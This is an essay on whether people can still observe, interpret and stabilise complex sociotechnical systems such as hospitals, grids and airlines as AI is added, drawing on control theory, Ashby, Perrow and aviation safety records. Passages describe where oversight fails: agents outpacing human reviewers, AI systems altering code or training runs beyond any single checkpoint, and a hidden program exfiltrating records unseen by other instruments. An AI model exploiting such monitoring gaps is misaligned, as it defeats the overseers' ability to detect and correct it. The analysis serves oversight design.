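# Whether people can still observe complex sociotechnical systems as AI is built into them

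## What it means to observe a sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour depends on how people, organisations and technology act on one another. An electricity grid is an example, since it consists of power stations and cables, the control-room staff who balance supply against demand, the companies that trade the power and the rules that bind them all. Hospitals, stock exchanges and large online services are also sociotechnical systems. The people who run such systems can collect more data about them every year and still understand them less. A firm may double its measurements while its services gain parts and connections even faster, so that its engineers take longer to explain a failure than before. Tshilidzi Marwala writes in *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, a June 2026 opinion piece from United Nations University that offers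 no data of its own, that organisations may become "more visible yet less understandable". As AI takes on more of the work inside these systems, it matters whether the people responsible can still see what is happening, make sense of it and act in time.

The IEEE reference page *Sociotechnical systems* traces the idea to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London, who found in the early 1950s that mechanised longwall coal mining had disrupted the small, self-managing teams that used to organise work underground. Inspecting the new machinery alone would not have revealed this. In *The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems*, Trist (1981) distinguished three levels of analysis: the immediate work system, the whole organisation and society at large. Someone can observe one level closely and know little about the others. A head nurse, for example, may know every patient on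 her ward but not know that the region is short of beds. Baxter, in *Socio-technical Systems*, notes that most systems now count as sociotechnical, yet most developers still treat the social and technical parts separately and so overlook how each depends on the other.

### State, complexity and systemic risk

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, an observer tries to find out a system's state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described the state as the least information about a system's past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For a weight on a spring, the state is two numbers, position and velocity (Chen, *State Space Intro*). Those numbers and the forces that will act on the weight determine how it will move.

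The state of a hospital can't be described in a short list. It includes the beds in use and the staff on shift, which computers record. It also includes whether the night nurses still trust a particular alarm, which usually leaves no record. *BEHAVE* (2026), a proposal for modelling groups of people as dynamical systems, treats the state as belonging to the group rather than to any one member. It includes a quantity in the model only if somebody can measure or identify it. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out the nurses' trust in the alarm, which still affects what happens next.

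Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system complex when it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. A system becomes more complex with more parts, more connections, more feedback and faster change. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Simon also noticed that scientists constantly treat very complicated subsystems as simple units, and that this usually works when they are careful. Managers do the same. A hospital director can treat the pharmacy as a unit that takes in prescriptions and sends out drugs, as long as its inner workings stay predictable.

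Small causes can also have large effects. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives the example of a minor sensor glitch that distorts an AI system's output while an operator happens to feel slightly doubtful about it. Either might be harmless alone, but together they can lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. Engineers could later find the glitch in the sensor's records, but they would be unlikely to find evidence of the operator's doubt.

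Systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads through connections or shared dependencies until a whole system is impaired. It makes observation harder because these connections and dependencies lie between organisations, and each organisation monitors them least.

### Three senses of observability

In control theory, observability measures how well an observer can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Under the strict definition in an IEEE entry, no information about an observable system's state stays permanently hidden from an outside observer. Suppose a car transmits only its speedometer reading. An observer can calculate how far the car has gone but not where it is, because two cars that leave different towns and drive at the same speeds send identical records. A single position fix would help, but reading the speedometer more often would not. Monitoring, the continuing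 collection and checking of chosen signals, can therefore be extensive while observability stays poor.

Gilbert (1963) stated that an unobservable system has ways of behaving that nobody can detect from the available outputs. Some of these may be dangerous. According to *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, older control engineering methods, which analysed a system from its external inputs and outputs, could miss instabilities inside it. Kalman found that for some systems whose internal rules change over time, the same responses fit both a stable system and an unstable one. His results concern linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and he wrote that nothing was then known about nonlinear problems of this kind. Engineers who have a linear system's equations can use a matrix calculation to determine whether it is observable. Nobody has such equations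 for a hospital, so there we can use the definition only as a standard to reason with.

Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" and changed its meaning. They work with telemetry, the data a system sends out about its own running, such as measurements, event logs and traces that follow one request from service to service. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, associates monitoring with metrics and logs that a team defines in advance, and observability with patterns that it doesn't. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of an engineering handbook, sets a stricter standard, under which engineers should be able to explain any condition their software gets into, even one they have never met, without writing new code to investigate it.

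In one example from the O'Reilly chapter, users complain of timeouts while the graphs show that even the 99.99th-percentile request is fast. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, a thousand requests lie beyond that percentile, and all of them could come from one customer. A team can find that customer if it kept the details of each request, but not if it kept only the summary figure. The chapter argues that monitoring stops working once there are more possible conditions than a team can recognise from past outages, though it gives no figure for where that happens. Its authors say they sell observability tools, so their judgment of older methods deserves some caution.

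In *Observability Engineering*, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026) complain that marketing has since blurred the term. They call observability a property of dependable software, as fundamental as reliability, whereas DORA defines it as tooling. The difference matters in practice because a company can buy a tool and its staff may still be unable to explain a strange failure.

In institutions, observability means that a regulator, board or manager can find out what is happening in something they are responsible for but do not run. What an engineer can see of a machine depends on its physics and where its sensors are placed, but what an institution can see depends much more on what the people being observed choose, or are required, to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares publicly released AI products with models that a developer uses only in-house. Public products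 generate signals that the company does not control, including user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. In-house models generate none of these, and regulators cannot independently determine which models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

Law can narrow the gap, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. After that, companies can generally meet their duties with periodic updates, which may not let a regulator follow how the product behaves in use.

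So a developer can have excellent observability in the software sense while its regulator has almost none. The same data could serve both. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes software that reads the telemetry a company already gathers for its engineers to find AI systems that need oversight. A trace of a single call to a model can record which model ran, which program or agent triggered it, what information the program retrieved first, whether anyone checked the output for quality or safety, how long the call took, and how much it cost. Traces help a regulator only if the company collects them and lets somebody else read them.

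### Observing, interpreting and stabilising

Observing a problem, interpreting it and stabilising the system are separate tasks, and people can fail at any one even when they are capable of the other two. If a pipe drips inside a wall, a householder may know what water does to plaster and where to find the stopcock, but fail to observe the leak because no sign of it reaches the room for months. A driver who sees a low oil pressure warning and could easily pull over, but mistakes it for a service reminder, fails to interpret the problem. A driver who feels the car slide on ice and knows why, but has no grip for braking or steering, fails to stabilise the car.

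Organisations have the same problems with observing and interpreting. People miss signals that are available to them because they struggle to sustain attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that oversight jobs often involve long stretches of passive watching, for which humans are poorly suited. Interpreting breaks down when people draw different conclusions from the same dashboard, as Marwala describes a data scientist and a board member doing. It also suffers when staff learn to satisfy the measure. In his example, a sales manager makes more calls because the monitoring system rewards them, so the number of calls rises whether or not the business does better.

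Stabilising a system takes more than being able to switch it off. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) warns that completely stopping an automated process can be risky, especially if some of the people involved do not know it has stopped. A warehouse crew, for example, might keep waiting for orders from a program that someone has switched off.

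Extra telemetry directly helps people observe a system. It may make the system harder to interpret, since there is more to read, and it doesn't give anyone new ways to intervene.

### What AI changes

An engineer can usually read the rule that a conventional program followed. Many AI models contain no readable rule, and their users rely on explanations that other software produces afterward. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that such explanations do not always match how the model actually works and can lead to overconfidence. People also interpret explanations through their existing beliefs and professional routines, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). A full trace shows which model produced a decision and what the program fetched beforehand, but not why the model decided as it did.

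A program that takes one action a second takes 3,600 in an hour, while a reviewer who spends one minute on each action gets through 60. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that oversight should focus on making behaviour observable while the system runs, and that this is only really possible through automation. Such speed also makes what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling more likely, where one part's failure reaches others before anyone can step in.

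An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with delegated authority and little step-by-step direction. Agents add interactions to a sociotechnical system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* predicts that the behaviour of several agents working together will be difficult to interpret, and suggests that people may not be able to oversee it in real time. The difficulty grows when an AI system can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later behaviour. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that no single checkpoint then captures the combined risk, whether it is an input filter, an output review or a periodic audit.

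Many organisations may also depend on the same few models, so a change to one model can affect several firms at once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that the effects may stay invisible within any one firm until they have become an industry-wide pattern of harm. Suppose 200 insurers use the same model to assess claims, each handles 5,000 claims a month, and an update makes the model wrongly refuse one claim in a hundred. Each insurer sees 50 extra refusals a month, which it could easily put down to chance. No single insurer has the data to see that there are 10,000 across the industry.

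AI can also help people observe more of a system. A language model can go through every log, incident note and customer complaint that a large company produces overnight, which no human team could do. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* adds that AI can fit an explanation to what a particular person already understands. The Mills Review recommended that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, develop supervision that uses AI agents. But people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, a dilemma that *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats as central. People still need that expertise to tell, for example, when an AI's summary of the logs is wrong.

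### Four measures

Detection lag is the time from when a problem starts to when someone able to act recognises it. Investigators often have to reconstruct a problem before they know when it began. Problems that nobody finds have no measured lag, so an average over known incidents overstates how well people detect problems.

Who notices a fault first is a separate matter from how quickly the team learns of it. Honeycomb (2017), a vendor of software tools, describes an engineering team whose dashboards are all green while users complain, and who learn about a serious problem hours later from user reports. Even if the complaints had arrived within a minute, the team's own instruments would have missed the fault.

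Reconstruction time is the time investigators need to establish what happened. It depends on which records survive, who may read them and how much proof the investigators require, so a court's reconstruction time is not directly comparable to an engineering team's.

Coverage is the share of a system's relevant parts and interactions that are measured. A company that measures each of its 100 services, but none of the interactions between the 4,950 possible pairs, covers about 2 per cent of the combined total. Most pairs never interact, so the true share is higher, but the company cannot tell how much higher unless it has mapped which services interact. A regulator that does not know which AI models exist cannot calculate coverage at all.

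People keep pace with a system when these measures hold steady or improve as the system grows. The measure of who noticed first improves when the operators' own staff or instruments find trouble before customers or other outsiders do. Holding steady is a lenient standard for detection lag, however. If a payment system goes from 100 faulty transactions a minute to 1,000, and its staff still need ten minutes to notice, the number of faulty transactions before they notice rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

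## What theory says about the limits of monitoring

Kalman's test of whether a linear system is observable comes down to counting independent equations.

### Working back from outputs to the state

Suppose a list of n numbers, x, describes the system's state. Each period the system multiplies x by a matrix A, which holds the rules for how the numbers affect one another. The instruments report Cx, where the matrix C describes what they measure. The first report is Cx, the next is CAx and the one after that is CA²x. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1) produces the observability matrix. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) sets out Kalman's rank condition, which says that the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that the reports supply n independent equations for the n unknowns. While the rules stay the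 same, reports after the nth add no independent equations, so they can't resolve any ambiguity about the state that the first n leave.

Suppose a regulator sees only the total losses of two firms. Each period, firm A's loss shrinks to 0.9 of what it was and firm B's to 0.5. The total is 10, then 7.4. If a and b are the starting losses, then a + b = 10 and 0.9a + 0.5b = 7.4. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.4a = 2.4, so the starting losses were 6 for firm A and 4 for firm B.

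If both firms keep 0.9, the second total is 9 whether the losses were 6 and 4, 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. The matrix then has rank 1 instead of 2, so the regulator cannot recover the split from any number of totals. It could do so if either firm reported its own loss once.

If the factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the matrix has full rank again and the regulator can in principle recover the split, calculating firm A's loss as a = 100 × (second total − 8.9). Losses of 6 and 4 give a second total of 8.96. If someone records it as 9.06, the regulator calculates that firm A lost 16 and firm B lost −6. The error of 0.1 changes the result by 10, whereas with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 it would change it by 0.25. Financial regulators also have to work with errors in their data on real networks of firms. Waiting longer for the second total delays detection but at first makes the result more accurate, because the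 firms' paths slowly separate. If the first total is exact, an error of 0.1 in the total nine periods later changes the result by only about 2.7. After that, waiting longer makes the result less accurate because the losses have shrunk so far.

Aguirre and colleagues describe a measure that Bernard Friedland proposed in 1975 to grade such cases. It multiplies the observability matrix by its transpose and divides the smallest eigenvalue of the result by the largest. An unobservable system scores zero. The firms with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 score about 0.018, and those with factors of 0.9 and 0.89 score about 0.000008. Both pairs pass Kalman's test, but only the first is of much use to a regulator with imperfect data.

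In nonlinear systems, whether measurements reveal the system's full state can also depend on what that state is. Aguirre and colleagues illustrate this with the Rössler system, a set of three equations that can produce chaotic motion. Someone who records the variable y and its first two derivatives can always recover the other variables. Someone who records z and its first two derivatives cannot recover the others when z is zero, and recovers them poorly when z is close to zero. An instrument may therefore work well in ordinary conditions and fail in the unusual ones that matter most.

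### Deciding where to put sensors

Engineers often have to choose sensors before they have any data, and they can't test every option, because a system of 100 parts has about 10^30 possible sets of sensors. In *Observability of complex systems*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013) use a diagram instead. They draw an arrow from one part to another whenever the second appears in the equation for how the first changes, since watching the first then gives some information about the second. They then group parts that can all reach one another along the arrows, and put at least one sensor in each group that no arrow enters from outside.

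Nothing outside such a group depends on it, so no arrow enters it and no instrument elsewhere can reveal anything about it. Suppose a program copies patient records to an outside address and changes nothing inside the hospital. Instruments elsewhere in the hospital would give the same readings whether or not the program existed, so the hospital can detect it only by monitoring the program itself or the connection it uses.

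In one example of 11 chemicals, Liu and colleagues found three such groups, containing one, two and three chemicals. Observing that system requires at least three sensors, one in each group, and there are six ways to choose them. The method selected 96 of 1,668 substances in the much larger network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *E. coli*, and 293 of 2,763 in human metabolism. Liu and colleagues proved that observing any system of this kind requires a sensor in each of these groups, but they did not prove that those sensors are always enough. When they generated 1,000 random reaction systems, the selected sensors were enough in every connected one.

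The method can fail in the two-firm example. If we draw the total as a third part of the diagram, arrows run from it to both firms and none runs back, so the method recommends watching the total alone. That works when the firms' factors differ but fails when they are equal, because a loss can then move from one firm to the other without changing the total. The method misses this because the diagram records who affects whom but leaves out the numbers. The same problem could arise if many firms hand the same decisions to copies of one AI model, since their responses may become so alike that nobody can use an aggregate figure to tell them apart.

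*A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (2018) reports that the method may choose the wrong variables and that reliably finding the smallest sufficient set is an unsolved problem. *Observability of Complex Systems: Finding the Gap* distinguishes theoretical observability, which assumes perfect data, from what researchers can estimate from real measurements. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues found that measurement noise leaves some combinations of variables much more uncertain than others. Liu and colleagues expected noise to increase the number of sensors needed but did not establish by how much.

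The method also needs a correct and current map. If a new program takes data from existing services and nothing depends on it, it creates a new group that needs its own sensor. Engineers who do not know about the program will not add one. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews sensor placements designed for uncertain and changing networks, but cautions that conditions derived for a specified linear spreading process do not give a number of sensors that works for every epidemic, in which chance affects who infects whom.

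Water networks are a favourable case for monitoring, because the pipes stay in place and water obeys known physical laws. *Sensor placement for real-life water distribution networks, ensuring observability under uncertainties* (van Gemert, Breschi and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter graph method to three Dutch networks. The method's guarantee holds however rough the pipes are, provided the network map is correct. The largest network had 132,893 pressures and flows to recover. A laptop took a little over two minutes to choose 9,380 sensors, about 7 per cent of that number. Networks with more loops tended to need a larger share, because sensors must determine the direction of flow around each loop. Yet utilities often cannot install even hundreds of sensors, because of cost, access and maintenance. The researchers suggest that finding leaks may not require full observability.

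These results make it harder to judge monitoring by the share of a system that is measured. Measuring 7 per cent of a water network can be enough to work out the rest, and grid operators likewise estimate voltages they don't measure. Measuring the same share of a hospital could leave almost everything unknown, because nobody has shown that patients, staff and software constrain one another as tightly as the parts of a water network do.

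### Having enough responses

An operator who knows a system's state still needs a suitable response. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby modeled this problem as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for each disturbance.

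Suppose a regulator has 32 possible responses to 1,024 possible disturbances. A table lists the outcome of each combination, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each outcome can then result from at most 32 disturbances, so all 1,024 must lead to at least 32 different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 10 and the responses 5, which leaves at least 5 for the outcomes. There will be more outcomes if the table is unfavorable or the regulator chooses poorly. But 32 outcomes may be tolerable if all of them are safe.

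People often state Ashby's law more strongly, saying that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this ignores buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without anyone choosing a response. Ashby allowed for buffering, and if each outcome can appear four times in a column, the minimum in the example falls from 32 outcomes to 8. Principia Cybernetica describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements.

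Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these controls carry about 6.3 bits a second. Since they are normally enough to keep the ship safe, the threats from gusts, shoals and traffic must normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

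By the same reasoning, a person who can only approve or reject an AI agent's actions, and who reviews 60 an hour, makes at most 60 bits of choices an hour. This may be enough if nearly all the agent's possible actions are harmless. Otherwise, extra dashboards won't help much, because the reviewer can still only approve or reject. Removing the agent's permission to make payments would help more. It acts as a buffer, blocking thousands of possible errors without requiring a decision about each one.

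Roger Conant and Ashby went further in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined the best regulator as one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible, measured by entropy. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest of the best regulators always uses the same one, so its response depends only on the system's state. Conant and Ashby called such a mapping from states to responses a model.

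That is a much weaker result than the title suggests. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it has such a mapping. So does a regulator that gives the same response in every state, if that response is always best, even though it contains no information about the system. John Wentworth made this criticism in a 2021 essay, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, and showed that a stronger conclusion needs stronger assumptions. If a regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many possible tasks it will face, it has to keep enough information to work out how likely each state is. Operators who must handle unfamiliar failures are closer to this case, but the 1970 theorem doesn't prove that they need a detailed model of their system.

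### Modules, and how AI can cross them

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* gives the best reason to think large systems can be monitored despite their many possible connections. It argues that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within their own module and only weakly with parts of other modules. In the short run each module behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. Simon's example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within each room but slowly between rooms, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough to measure the temperature throughout the building.

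A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. If the parts form ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs, or 450 in all. If the modules affect one another only as wholes, there are another 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. Modules reduce the work of responding as well as observing. For example, a ward manager can deal with most of the ward's problems and pass on only those that affect the rest of the hospital.

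Using power grids as examples, Yang, Wang and Motter (2013) found in *Network Observability Transitions* that community structure, in which a network's nodes form clusters, makes it easier to place measurements well but also makes networks substantially more sensitive to attacks on their observability.

AI can be added without disturbing these boundaries. A model that reads scans in one department and sends its findings in a fixed format leaves the count at 495, even if its internal workings are hard to understand. An agent that can read from and write to all 100 parts adds only 100 direct links, but it lets any part affect any other in two steps, so all 4,950 pairs can again interact. How many of those pairs matter depends on what the agent does, so its permissions and record of actions are more useful to an investigator than the organisation chart.

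Modules can also fail together without exchanging any messages, as the insurers did when they shared a faulty model. Simon's simplification relies on modules influencing one another slowly. If automated buying in one department responds to another department's stock figures within a second, while staff within each department confer once a day, a weekly summary of each department will leave out most of the interaction between departments.

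### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow thought that in some industries good management could no longer prevent serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he examined systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, in which failures can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. In such systems, Perrow argued, small failures will occasionally combine into a large accident. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

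His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the plant sent the signal to close the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Nobody shut a backup valve for more than two hours. The operators had many instruments and alarms, but none measured the valve's position directly.

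Perrow doubted that one organisation could handle both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. To deal with unexpected interactions, people on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each device is another part that can fail or give misleading information.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who led the high-reliability school at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to combine central control with local judgment. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy for routine work, but when flying became intense, decisions passed to whoever was best placed to make them. Even the most junior sailor on the deck could halt flight operations. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and learned from small errors. The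 researchers concluded that redundancy, practice and a shared concern for safety can keep a complex, tightly coupled operation reliable. But they studied organisations with good records, so we cannot tell how many others did the same things and failed.

Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose a case that seemed to favour the high-reliability school, since the armed forces made safety a high priority and no accidental war had occurred. In the archives he found many close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at several bases. At one base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

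In another of Sagan's cases, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber in the air near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if contact with it was lost. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base while carrying four hydrogen bombs. There was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had destroyed the base, commanders would have lost both the radar and the crew meant to check on it, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

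Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that organisations learned less from near misses than the high-reliability school expected, because units had reasons to hide mistakes and secrecy kept lessons from spreading. I think his case against complacency is persuasive, but it does not settle the dispute. Supporters of the high-reliability school can answer that safeguards stopped every one of these incidents from becoming a war, and neither theory specifies how many near misses would count against it. Perrow also rated industries' complexity and coupling by judgment, without a measurement that other researchers could repeat.

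### Warning signs before a sudden change

The methods described so far need a map of the system or people who know it well. Ecologists and physicists have looked for warning signs they can detect without either. Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

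In the simplest model, a system carries a fraction λ of its deviation from normal into the next period, and a random shock adds to it. If the shocks have variance s², the variance v of the deviations must satisfy v = λ²v + s², so v = s²/(1 − λ²). With s² equal to 1, the variance is about 1.3 when λ is 0.5, 5.3 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99. A deviation takes one period to halve in the first case, nearly seven in the second and 69 in the third. At λ = 1 the system no longer recovers. If both the variance and the similarity between successive readings rise, an observer therefore has some reason to suspect that recovery is weakening.

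Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this on a whole lake in an experiment they published in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, until the food web changed, and compared the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Larger shocks can raise a false alarm. If λ stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size, the variance rises to about 5.3, almost the same as if λ had risen to 0.9 and the shocks had not changed. The correlation between successive readings can separate the two cases, unless the shocks themselves have started to last longer. Measuring that correlation also takes a long record. At λ = 0.99 a deviation persists for around a hundred periods, so 200 readings contain only a few independent swings.

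Another problem is that researchers often test the signals on systems they already know collapsed, which can make the signals look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings ran simulations for *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) and found that systems that collapsed purely by chance often showed apparent warnings beforehand, although their underlying stability had not changed. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose 10 systems in 1,000 are approaching collapse, and a test detects 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the healthy ones. It will raise 107 alarms, of which 8 are correct.

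Some sudden changes give no such warning. A large enough shock can push a system into a different state while its recovery rate is still normal. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen searched Greenland ice cores for warning signals before abrupt warmings in the last ice age and found none. They concluded in 2010 that chance fluctuations had probably triggered the warmings. A software update can likewise give no gradual warning, because it can change how a system responds in the interval between two readings.

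### What the theorems leave open

Kalman's condition and Ashby's law are mathematical results, so better technology cannot overcome them where their assumptions hold. Ashby stressed that his law concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. If two firms have equal factors, neither a human nor an AI analyst can recover each firm's losses from their totals. An AI analyst can, however, ask for a different measurement or notice that the factors have changed, and this may be where AI helps most.

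People have to learn from experience whether a particular hospital or exchange meets the assumptions, including which disturbances really differ, how many the system absorbs by itself, and whether its modules remain largely separate after an AI agent is added. Near-decomposability is a claim about the structure of many systems, and any particular system may be an exception. The dispute between Perrow and his critics is slow to resolve because it concerns rare events. Only records of actual failures can show how many minutes staff will need to notice a fault, or how many months investigators will need to explain it.

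## Commercial aviation: monitoring that grew with automation

Airlines have recorded their failures for longer and in more detail than almost any other industry, and they kept doing so as computers took over much of the flying. Commercial aviation is therefore where people should be most able to keep pace with an increasingly automated system.

Fatal accidents have become less frequent. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there was one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers only jets but goes back further. It shows a fatal accident rate 60 per cent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, while departures rose by 22 per cent. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, including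 0.11 fatal accidents per million. The overall accident rate varies a lot from year to year, and it rose from 1.87 per million in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025).

The rate for accidents of all kinds has improved much less. IATA's average was 1.27 per million flights over the last five years and 1.31 over the last ten. Part of the reason may be that one of IATA's thresholds for counting an accident is $1 million of damage, which it has not adjusted for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents qualify over time. Counts of fatal accidents also depend on definitions. IATA counted eight in 2025 and ICAO four. Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined what kind of accident it was.

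### How the records work together

Every large airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder that can survive a crash. Early data recorders scratched a handful of readings, such as altitude and airspeed, onto metal foil. US rules now require at least 88 readings on newer airliners, and many aircraft store more than a thousand. Automation made it cheaper to record more readings, because the aircraft's computers already exchange these measurements.

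Airlines also download data from ordinary flights, a practice known in the United States as flight operational quality assurance. Software searches the data for events such as hard landings and approaches flown too fast. If many crews land safely but too fast on the same runway, the airline can change its procedures before a plane runs off the end.

Instruments can't record why a crew misread a chart, so aviation also relies on people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

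The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names before adding the reports to a public database. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) notes that federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone.

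ASIAS, a shared database, combines flight data and reports from many operators, again without names. It grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. As with the 200 insurers, the combined data can reveal a pattern that each company alone would attribute to chance.

When an accident happens, an independent agency investigates. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can criticise the FAA because it neither regulates airlines nor controls traffic. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Many countries investigate badly or late. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with those rules. The figure was 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries,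 and 19 per cent in Africa.

These sources work at different speeds. A collision warning reaches the cockpit within seconds, while a full investigation usually takes more than a year. Shared data fall in between. PSA Airlines, a US regional carrier, told the NTSB that it waited three to six months for data it had submitted to appear in ASIAS.

### How much credit monitoring deserves

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) attributes the long decline in accidents to better technology and a positive safety culture. The case for technology is strong. Airbus's newer aircraft have flight envelope protection, in which computers stop the pilot from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. Airbus's *Accident Rates* reports that the first generation of aircraft with this protection had 90 per cent fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the previous generation.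 The protection works whether or not anyone reads flight records. However, Airbus sells these aircraft, and airlines that can afford new ones may also train their crews better, which could explain some of the difference.

Comparisons between regions don't isolate the effect of monitoring either. The Commonwealth of Independent States completes the largest share of its accident reports, yet its airlines' five-year accident rate is more than twelve times that of North Asia, which completes 67 per cent. Investigations may still be useful, because a report can prevent accidents in other countries. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, but safer airlines may be more likely to join.

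Monitoring and design also depend on each other. Engineers need investigators to tell them what causes crashes. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are about to hit the ground. Monitoring did much to show the industry what to fix, but nobody has measured how much of the decline is due to monitoring alone.

### Bainbridge's ironies

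Good records do not ensure that a pilot can take over when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial plants. Because designers consider people unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are often the rarest and hardest parts of the job, and operators have to do them with skills that fade without use.

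The operator also lacks a recent sense of how the system has been behaving. Bainbridge noted that workers in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving, whereas someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency may have only seconds to do so.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the leak is serious. An autopilot can similarly mask the effects of ice building up on a wing. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to warn operators of such trends and to fail in an obvious way.

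She also saw a difficulty in asking people to check a computer installed because it made better decisions than they did. If the computer weighs more factors than they can, and faster, they can only judge whether its results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

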